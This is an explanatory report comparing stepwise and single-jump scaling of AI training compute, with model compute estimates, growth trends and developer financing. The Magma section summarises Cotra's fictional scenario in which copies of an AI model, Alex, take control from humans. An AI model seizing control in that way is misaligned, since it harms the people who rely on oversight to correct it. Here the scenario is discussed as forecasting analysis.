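# Would AI developers scale up step by step or in one large jump before transformative AI?

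## The question and the two paths it compares

Developers make the AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants by training them. A model starts as a huge collection of more or less random numbers. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the numbers shift slightly towards values that would have scored better. A training run is this whole process, from the initial numbers to a finished model. Bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so companies that want far more capable AI expect to need far bigger runs.

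AI developers could scale up to transformative AI in two ways. A company could train a series of models, each perhaps ten times the size of the last, and sell each one while it prepares the next. Or it could go from a modest model to an enormous one in a single training run. The choice affects how much money the company risks on one untested attempt, and how much warning everyone else gets before very powerful systems arrive.

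### Measuring a training run

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating point operations. Each operation is a computer multiplying or adding two numbers, as host Daniel Filan explains in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, including any later reinforcement learning (training by reward). These totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Going from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP is an increase of three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold.

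Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a September 2025 article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the example of a hundred H100s running for two months at 30% of peak speed, which perform about 10^23 FLOP in total. Longer runs allow more computation, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense. At the same 30%, a nine-month run of 10^27 FLOP needs around 140,000 H100s, and one of 10^30 FLOP needs 140 million. Newer chips would reduce both numbers, but the larger run would still need a thousand times as many chips as the smaller one.

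Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, which raw FLOP counts leave out. If a new technique gets the same result from half the computation, a run of 10^27 FLOP with that technique counts as 2 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman, a researcher who studies how fast AI might advance, cited estimates that better algorithms were doubling effective compute in less than a year. At one doubling a year, a model with ten times the training compute of a model two years older would have forty times its effective compute. The step size between two flagship models, which is the ratio of their raw training compute, will therefore usually understate the step in effective compute. Shulman cautioned that some of what looks like progress in software is really a product of spending, because a developer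 with more hardware can run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

Once training ends, the developer can run the model to answer requests, which is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but serving millions of users takes a lot, and the chips that do this can't train the next model at the same time.

Both paths lead to transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Her test was whether economic growth became ten times faster, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. She deliberately left open whether one program or a whole industry of them would have this impact.

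### Three steps or one leap

Suppose a company's best model was trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the company believes that transformative AI will require 10^30. On the incremental path, it trains models of 10^28, 10^29 and 10^30 FLOP, and puts each to use before training the next. On the single-jump path, it trains only the 10^30 FLOP model. A thousandfold increase is realistic, since Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will need a thousand times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing.

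| | Incremental path | Single-jump path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New training runs | 10^28, 10^29, 10^30 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| Total compute | 1.11 × 10^30 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| Compute spent before the first new model is finished | 10^28 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| New models in use before the last one | Two | None |

The two intermediate models are cheap by comparison. Together they add 11% to the compute of the final run, because each run is a tenth of the one after it. Smaller steps would cost more. A company that only doubled each time would need ten runs to cover the same thousandfold, and the nine before the last would almost double the bill. (In money the early runs weigh somewhat more than in FLOP, since computation gets cheaper over time.)

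The extra 11% of compute gives the company the option to stop partway. If the 10^28 model disappoints, the company has used 1% of the compute that the jump would have taken. Epoch AI expects investors to reason this way, increasing compute tenfold at a time and deciding at each step whether to continue, because a failed thousandfold scale-up would be ruinously expensive. Its argument is about a company's total hardware, which can grow at a different rate from its largest training run. For a year or two, a company can enlarge its runs faster than its stock of chips by giving training a bigger share of the chips.

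Scaling up in steps adds time. Three nine-month training runs take more than two years, even if the company never pauses between them to see what customers will pay for, while a single run takes nine months. The jump saves less time than this suggests, though, because the company has to assemble all the hardware first. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait between planning a project and deploying the model, with four to five years for anything that requires a new cutting-edge chip factory.

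The intermediate models also bring in revenue and information. Customers learn what the 10^28 model is good for, and engineers learn whether their methods still work at that size, before anyone commits a hundred times as much compute. A company that jumps has to guess at both from its 10^27 model and small experiments.

### Magma and Alex

*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) tells a fictional story close to the single jump, in which a company called Magma trains one powerful model, Alex, to do the work of scientists. On a Future of Life Institute podcast that November, *Ajeya Cotra on how Artificial Intelligence Could Cause Catastrophe* (2022), Cotra described Magma as an amalgam of all the tech companies. Magma first keeps Alex on its own servers and trains it on a wide range of tasks, largely with human ratings as the reward. It then sets many copies to work on research and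 development, and the copies eventually take control from humans.

Cotra focused on the training method and the motives it might produce, and she simplified the rest. She has Magma train Alex "from scratch" in one giant run, without reusing earlier training, mainly because that is easier to explain. Earlier AI has also barely changed the world Alex enters, so research and the economy still move at about their 2022 pace. She wrote that the scenario was very unlikely to happen in this exact form.

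The second assumption, that no earlier system has had much effect, brings the story close to the single-jump path, because it is harder to reconcile with a series of ever larger models in commercial use. Training "from scratch" only means that the developer does not start from an older model's weights, so a company could scale up in tenfold steps and still train every model from scratch.

Cotra actually expected a slower and messier path, in which capabilities would improve more gradually, different models would specialise, and companies would train large models continuously over many years, with "no real line" between deploying one model and training its successor. By the time of transformative AI, the leading systems would have had years of training through the work of deployed predecessors. She does not argue for this at length in the essay, but her AXRP interview from the year before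 contains some grounds for expecting spending to grow gradually. She said that people are "pretty risk averse at these sums" and that the revenue the industry returns to investors helps determine how much anyone has available to spend.

She wrote about the single run anyway, partly because it made the argument about training much easier to follow, and she thought the argument would also apply to more realistic cases. It was also the more frightening case, since it leaves less time to develop safer methods or to experiment on weaker systems. And she had met machine-learning researchers who thought this route more likely than she did but worried less about the outcome, so an argument based on their assumption might advance the discussion.

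Cotra did not rule the scenario out either. She wrote that the sooner transformative AI came, the more likely it was to come in roughly this way, and she put the chance of its arriving within ten years at more than 5%. Her set-up suggests why, since on a short timeline the world has little time to change before Alex appears. But if a generation of models takes about a year, even five years leaves room for several generations, each in use before the next. An early date therefore makes a single jump more likely only if it also leaves too little time for intermediate models, or if those models turn out to matter little.

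Cotra also considered a stepwise version of her story. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from moderately useful to far beyond human ability. In a softer takeoff, Magma would already be using somewhat weaker predecessors of Alex to automate parts of its research. Cotra was not convinced that this made the situation much safer. The most important exception was that models almost as capable as Alex might help people supervise it, and a company that makes one large jump would not have such models.

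### Earlier versions of the stepwise picture

Two years before the Magma essay, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. The estimates spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra told AXRP that she used a single model as a proxy because its cost can be calculated. She combined that cost with a forecast of what anyone would be willing to spend. In the forecast, spending starts at about a billion dollars, doubles every few months for five years and then every couple of years, and levels off at around 1% of GDP.

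That forecast is gradual, but it gives the most that anyone would pay in a given year, not the path of one company's models. A latecomer with enough money could wait until the curve reached the required sum and then train one giant model, and the forecast would still be right. The curve was also too low, at least in combination with her other assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later comparison with real data, which found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute.

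Shulman came closer to the stepwise picture on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that anyone could scale four or five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, without spending trillions of dollars. Shulman answered that the question at each point is whether the next step looks worth taking, given its risk and the revenue it would add. He was sure that spending on a training run would reach a billion dollars and thought it could reach a hundred billion. A trillion would involve building more chip factories. He was describing the industry as a whole, with Google and Microsoft as examples.

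Patel put the idea in terms of a single company. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI spends $100 million on GPT-4, earns $500 million from it, and has $400 million left for its successor, four times what it spent on GPT-4. Epoch AI's 2025 article compares tenfold increments with a thousandfold leap, but the decision-makers it considers are investors in computing hardware. It is unclear who first described one company scaling up in tenfold steps and selling each model along the way.

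### Compute, capability and what the public sees

"Gradual" can describe a developer's training compute, the abilities of its models, or the changes that people outside the company notice. Evidence that one of these is gradual is weak evidence that the others are.

A large part of the dispute over takeoff is whether steady growth in compute brings steady growth in ability. Cotra told the Future of Life Institute that she saw a large quantitative distance between the language models of 2022 and Alex, but no qualitative leap. She agreed with her host, however, that one bad step can ruin a long plan, and thought it plausible that a system's usefulness would rise at about the point where its failure rate per step fell low enough. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes a 21-step plan about 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the plan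 about 81% of the time. An ordinary increase in compute might therefore raise accuracy on single steps by nine percentage points and take the model from nearly useless at the whole job to fairly dependable.

A company can scale up step by step while the public sees one large jump. Suppose the company in the example trains its 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP models, uses both only for its own research, and sells the 10^30 model. It has taken three tenfold steps, but its customers go straight from the 10^27 model to the 10^30 one. A single run to 10^30 FLOP can be gradual in a different sense, because engineers can test the unfinished model when it reaches 10^28 and 10^29. They might watch its abilities grow for months before anyone outside the company knows the run exists.

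## How much larger each new model has been

The tenfold steps in the example are a simplification. OpenAI's early models differed in size by much more than that. Some later flagship models were barely larger than their predecessors, and GPT-5 was probably smaller.

The table compares the flagship models of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, with those of xAI, which makes Grok. All the estimates come from Epoch AI. Those for the first three GPT models are from its list of notable models since 2010, and those for GPT-4, GPT-4.5, Grok 2 and Grok 3 are from a list of very large models it compiled in mid-2025. Epoch AI put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which made it the largest known training run until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra now has the highest estimate of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the research publication Our World in Data, which charts Epoch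 AI's database.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Step from previous flagship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 106× |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 163× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 68× |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 (possibly much higher) | 3× (possibly 10× or more) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably below GPT-4.5 | Probably below 1× |
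| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 15× GPT-4.5 on these figures; more over GPT-5 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 15× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 1.1× |

Up to GPT-4, each generation was roughly 70 to 160 times the size of the last. OpenAI could make increases this large because the training runs were small. At the speeds used earlier in this report, a hundred H100 chips could repeat GPT-3's training in about four months. A hundredfold increase from Astra would take about ten million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, running for nearly five months.

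*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, explains why the old pattern was hard to keep up. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold every year. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, called that unrealistic. He thought a hundredfold step every three years might be feasible, though even that requires capacity to grow about fivefold a year.

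### How reliable the estimates are

Developers sometimes report a model's training compute. When they don't, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations, using the model's design and the amount of training data. If it can't do that, it can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, or work backwards from the cost. If those details are missing too, it may infer compute from the model's scores on standard tests.

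According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's 90% interval extends a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and about 31 for a "speculative" one. A step size is the ratio of two estimates, so it combines their errors. If both estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, the ratio is accurate to within a factor of about 5. Epoch AI labelled its figures for Grok 2 and Grok 3 "high-precision", which may correspond to that best case. Even then, the 15-fold step between them could be anywhere from 3-fold to about 70-fold.

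The figure for GPT-4.5 is less reliable and probably too low. Epoch AI appears to have inferred it from test scores, using the relationship between compute and scores in other models. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for its size, so the method would underestimate its compute. Other evidence also suggests a bigger training run. One of OpenAI's system architects has said that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters of chips because no single cluster was big enough. Epoch AI has also guessed that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4.

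If GPT-4.5 did use ten times GPT-4's compute, it used about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Astra would then be 4.5 times larger than GPT-4.5, instead of 15 times. The total increase from GPT-4 to Astra would still be about 45-fold.

The Grok estimates aren't fully consistent either. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning had taken as much compute as the earlier stage of training. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, the earlier stage took 2.5 × 10^26, well below the total for Grok 3. Either Grok 4 started from a base model that took less compute than Grok 3, or at least one of the estimates is wrong. Transformer also found disagreement about xAI's largest run, which some people put at 10^27 FLOP and others nearer 10^26.

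The compute estimate for Astra is at least consistent with what OpenAI has said about the hardware. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's training run was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at its Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Blackwell chips, which each perform about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at peak. At 30% of peak, 100,000 of them would take a little under five months to perform 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a plausible length for a training run.

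PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that 400,000 GPUs are planned for Astra's successor. With similar chips and a run of the same length, training compute would increase about fourfold. A tenfold increase would also need faster chips or a longer run. The date is uncertain because, according to Last Week in AI, OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold around Astra's release.

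By December 2026, Epoch AI's database held 1,102 notable models. Epoch AI calls a model notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, had more than a million monthly users or cost over a million dollars to develop. About half of these models, including many of the newest leading ones, had no estimate of training compute. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is not in that group, possibly just because outsiders know too little about its recent models to estimate their training compute.

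Training compute is especially hard to estimate for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI doesn't infer it from test scores, because the extra computation these models use while answering also raises their scores. Its mid-2025 list therefore had no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Tenfold every year and a half

Training compute has grown more steadily across the industry than at any one company. Our World in Data estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. At these rates, a tenfold increase takes about 19 months for notable models and 17 months for the largest language models (12 divided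 by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor).

| Series | Growth per year | Months per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notable models since 2010 | 4.3× | 19 |
| Largest language models since 2020 | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | 17 (15 to 20) |
| OpenAI, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra | 5.7× | 16 |
| OpenAI, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 3.0× | 25 |

The size of each step depends on both the growth rate and how long a developer waits between flagships. At fivefold growth a year, a company takes tenfold steps if it releases a flagship every 17 months and hundredfold steps if it waits 34 months. OpenAI waited about 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the 68-fold step equals growth of about 4.5-fold a year, close to the general trend. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was clearly faster than the trend, at 163-fold in 15 months.

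Since GPT-4, OpenAI has increased its training compute more slowly than the industry trend of fivefold a year. If it had kept to that trend, a flagship model in September 2026 would have used about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the estimate for Astra. Part of the gap may be because GPT-4 was unusually large for its time.

The trend also follows the models trained with the most compute, which have not always been the best. In September 2025 Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its rivals. The trend could therefore keep rising while several leading developers hardly enlarged their training runs.

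### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 very likely had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5, but it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI allocating compute differently.

Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, a model practises predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training is the training that follows, such as reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, where a program can check the answers. Until 2024, pretraining usually took about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to improve models with much larger amounts of reinforcement learning, which led to the first reasoning models.

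Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, pretraining falls to $20 million and post-training stays at $2 million, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI bases the factor of ten on limited data, and the factor varies from one test to another.

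This explains how OpenAI could make do with less compute, but not why it chose to. It could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or post-trained a smaller model until the total matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks that neither was practical in time. Reinforcement learning at a new scale takes many experiments, and each one costs more on a larger model, because the model has to attempt the practice problems over and over. Someone also has to design and collect those problems. Meanwhile Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI seems to have pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025. (GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5.)

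A smaller model is also cheaper to run. OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, an earlier and smaller model. Epoch AI is unsure how much running costs mattered, since a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one.

A shortage of chips was another reason not to scale up GPT-5 as much as earlier models. If GPT-5 had followed the earlier pattern, it would have needed at least 10^27 FLOP. To train a model that large, You told Transformer, OpenAI would have had to tie up around half of its chips for three months, leaving too few for customers and experiments. He called that "pretty irresponsible".

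Epoch AI counts only the final training run. Although that run was smaller for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, Epoch thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. If a developer uses a large model to write training material for a small one, the small model's total should arguably also include some of the large model's training compute.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

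Post-training improved models with so little extra compute partly because it started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten brings it to 10% and adds only 9% to the total. Another tenfold increase makes the two stages equal and raises the total by about 80%. The next multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

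Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimated in October 2025 how much each of these increases improves a model. His main evidence was OpenAI's published charts of o1 and o3's scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students. Over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, scores rose from about 26% to 88%, or roughly 15 percentage points each time. A model could get a similar gain by using about three times as much computation on each answer.

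Ord then compared this with pretraining. He treated a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the size of one early GPT generation, as equivalent to a thousandfold increase in computation per answer. On his figures, matching that through reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase. This implies that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps only slightly more than doubling pretraining. That is well worth doing when it adds 9% to total training computation, but when it multiplies the total by 5.5, a developer would do better to enlarge pretraining.

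Epoch AI's figures are more favourable to reinforcement learning. It estimates that in the early reasoning models, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining, whereas Ord's conversion makes it equivalent to increasing pretraining by less than half. Much of the disagreement is about how to treat longer answers. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought, and Ord credits most of the initial improvement to that extra thinking, which the developer pays for again with every answer. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra thinking. Ord's estimate depends on a small number of charts, some without numbers on the compute axis, and he called the conversion to GPT generations an educated guess. Neither estimate covers the training methods of 2026.

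They agree that the pause in compute growth had to end. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start growing again, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. Growth did resume with Astra. You had separately guessed that nobody would complete a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Astra's total came close to that in September 2026, but it includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

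### Releases between flagships

The table leaves out most of the models that OpenAI's customers used. In the two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the company released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.1 and o3, among others. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 Turbo used about as much training compute as GPT-4, and that GPT-4o used 1.8 times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o's base model, so it didn't need to pretrain a new one.

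Developers often build new products on an existing base model. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its earlier V3. Because of this reuse, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts training runs instead of products, and treats R1 and V3 as one model. A new product can be much more capable than the last one with almost no increase in total training compute.

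Astra's step is harder to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more recent than the original GPT-5. If GPT-5.6 Sol already used a larger base model than GPT-5, Astra's step over its immediate predecessor was smaller than the table implies.

Compute has not grown steadily at other developers either. By Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used about a third of the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a little over twice as much as Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 used more than four times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these estimates are rough, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

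"Each about ten times larger" is therefore more accurate as an average than as a description of particular models. OpenAI's training compute grew roughly 490,000-fold from GPT-2 to Astra, over five flagship releases, an average of about 14-fold each. The individual steps ranged from a probable decrease to an increase of more than a hundredfold. Grok 3's increase was fairly close to tenfold, and those of GPT-4.5 and Astra may have been too, depending on how large GPT-4.5 was.

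The early hundredfold steps show that developers will skip a tenfold step when the larger training run is cheap enough. Since GPT-4, however, the estimates for these two companies show no clear step much larger than 15-fold. OpenAI took three and a half years to get from GPT-4 to a model about 45 times larger. Unless a developer has kept a far larger model to itself, none has come close to a thousandfold jump.

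## How revenue from one model pays for the next

If each model costs ten times as much as the last, the successor to a $1 million model costs $10 million, which a start-up can raise from a few investors, but the successor to a $1 billion model costs $10 billion. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint how developers had been paying for such increases.

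### Profitable models in a loss-making company

In Amodei's example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023. In 2024 it earns $200 million from that model and spends $1 billion training the next. In 2025 it earns $2 billion from the second model and spends $10 billion training a third. It therefore loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

Amodei suggested thinking of each model as a separate company. In his example, the first model costs $100 million and earns $200 million, and the second costs $1 billion and earns $2 billion, so both make a profit. The developer still loses money overall because it is already paying for the next model, which costs ten times as much, while the current one earns revenue. He compared this to a drug company that develops one drug, then ten if the first one works, then a hundred.

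Amodei called the example cartoonish and left out the cost of inference. Collison suggested that real models earned back their costs within nine to twelve months, but Amodei wouldn't confirm any figure. He said only that the business looked "very viable" when each model was considered separately.

The example works only if customers pay about ten times as much for each new model, which Amodei thought they might. He said that if a company spends ten times more on training and its model improves from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student, a pharmaceutical company will often value the new model at about ten times the old one. Anthropic's sales had also grown at roughly this pace. It had no revenue at the start of 2023, and Amodei said it had met his targets of $100 million in the first year and $1 billion in the next. By mid-2025, its revenue was running at well over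 $4 billion a year.

### When a series of models pays for itself

Suppose the last model cost C, and each model costs g times as much as the one before. Each model also earns m times its own cost, after paying for inference. In a year when the company sells the last model and trains the next, it takes in mC and spends gC. Its cash flow for the year is

C × (m − g).

The table follows three generations with m = 2, first with Amodei's tenfold growth in cost and then with fourfold growth.

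| | Cost of new model (g = 10) | Earnings from last model | Cash flow | Cost of new model (g = 4) | Earnings from last model | Cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | $100m | None | −$100m | $100m | None | −$100m |
| Year 2 | $1bn | $200m | −$800m | $400m | $200m | −$200m |
| Year 3 | $10bn | $2bn | −$8bn | $1.6bn | $800m | −$800m |

Investors have to put in $8.9 billion over three years when g is 10 and $1.1 billion when g is 4. After the first model, they cover 80% of the cost of each new one when g is 10 and half when g is 4. In general, their share is 1 − m/g. It stays the same from one generation to the next, but the amount they invest grows by a factor of g each time.

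The series pays for itself only if m is at least g. A company whose models each earn four times their cost can keep taking fourfold steps with no new money after the first $100 million. In Dwarkesh Patel's hypothetical example, GPT-4 earned five times its cost, so m was 5 and OpenAI could have paid for a successor five times as expensive. (Patel's own figure was four times, because he first subtracted the cost of GPT-4.)

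The factor g measures money, so it isn't quite the same as the step size, which measures FLOP. If computation becomes 30% cheaper between two runs, a tenfold step in FLOP costs only seven times as much.

Scaling up in steps can reduce the amount a company needs from investors even when m is well below g. Suppose a company has earned $200 million from a $100 million model and wants to train one that costs $100 billion. If it does this in one jump, investors have to provide $99.8 billion. If it takes three tenfold steps and each model earns twice its cost (m = 2), they provide $0.8 billion, then $8 billion, then $80 billion, for a total of $88.8 billion. The total is lower because the two intermediate models cost $11 billion but earn $22 billion. An intermediate model reduces the amount needed from investors whenever it earns more than it cost, meaning m is above 1. Investors also provide 90%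 of the $88.8 billion at the last step, after they have seen how well the two intermediate models sell.

Amodei described two ways the growth could end. In the first, models become too expensive to enlarge, and the company becomes very profitable. If the company in his example kept training models of the third size, it would earn $20 billion a year and spend $10 billion. In the second, models stop improving, and the company earns nothing from its last and largest investment. If that were the third model, the company would lose $10 billion, nine times the combined profit from the first two.

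### Anthropic's accounts

Outsiders could only guess whether real models earned enough to pay for their successors until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025. A week later Anthropic added its third-quarter results, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers them in detail. The 2025 figures in the table below come from Reuters' reporting on an earlier draft of the prospectus, as summarised in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

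| | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $4.6bn | $7.3bn | 0.63 | −$8.1bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 2.08 | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | Nearly $10bn | About 1.7 | −$0.6bn |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in about 67 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. Two quarters later, it took in more than two dollars and made its first operating profit.

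The 2.08 is Anthropic's revenue in one quarter divided by its compute spending in that quarter, which includes inference for current customers and training for future models. Anthropic could therefore raise the ratio just by training less, without any model earning more. This makes it different from m, which compares what a model earns over its whole life, after inference costs, with what it cost to train, perhaps a year earlier.

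The ratio does show whether revenue is covering the next model. It is at least 1 when the revenue left after paying for inference covers training, which is the condition that m is at least g, ignoring salaries and other costs. In Amodei's example, which has no inference, the ratio is m/g, or 0.2. Anthropic's ratio was already much higher in 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 its revenue exceeded its total compute costs by about $6 billion.

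That surplus also gives a rough idea of m. According to Epoch AI, The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. The surplus from the second quarter of 2026 alone was almost one and a half times that, so the models of 2025 may well have earned back their training costs several times over. But some of the revenue came from newer models, and the prospectus figures don't show how much. An exact calculation would also need the split between training and inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public track how developers allocate their compute.

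Anthropic's results worsened in the third quarter because its spending on compute rose by about three-quarters while its revenue rose 47%. About $5 billion of the compute was under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts. It also took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic would still have made an operating profit without that charge and stock-based pay.

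Anthropic's cash flow looks better than its profits. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. The company's reported losses, including a net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, come mostly from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and when the company's estimated value rose, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

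Investors have nevertheless given Anthropic far more than it has needed so far. It raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand. Revenue had paid for most of its spending, so almost all of the investors' money was left for the much larger spending to come.

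Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, and it can't cancel much of this. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that roughly $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, compared with a current rate of about $40 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover this. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI notes that the largest developers' plans cost far more than their current profits. But judging by how Anthropic has financed its expansion, Epoch AI doesn't expect a lack of financing to be the first thing to stop compute growth.

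### Revenue growth against compute growth

A developer comes closer to paying for its own models when its revenue grows faster than its spending on compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, less than it now spends in a week.

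Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute spending. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026). It reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and $80 billion in October.

OpenAI's revenue has grown at about the same rate as its compute spending. Its annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't directly comparable because, when customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

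If OpenAI's revenue and costs grow at the same rate, its loss grows too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported 2025 results as $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. Revenue covered 38% of costs. If both tripled, revenue would still cover 38%, but the loss would be about $63 billion.

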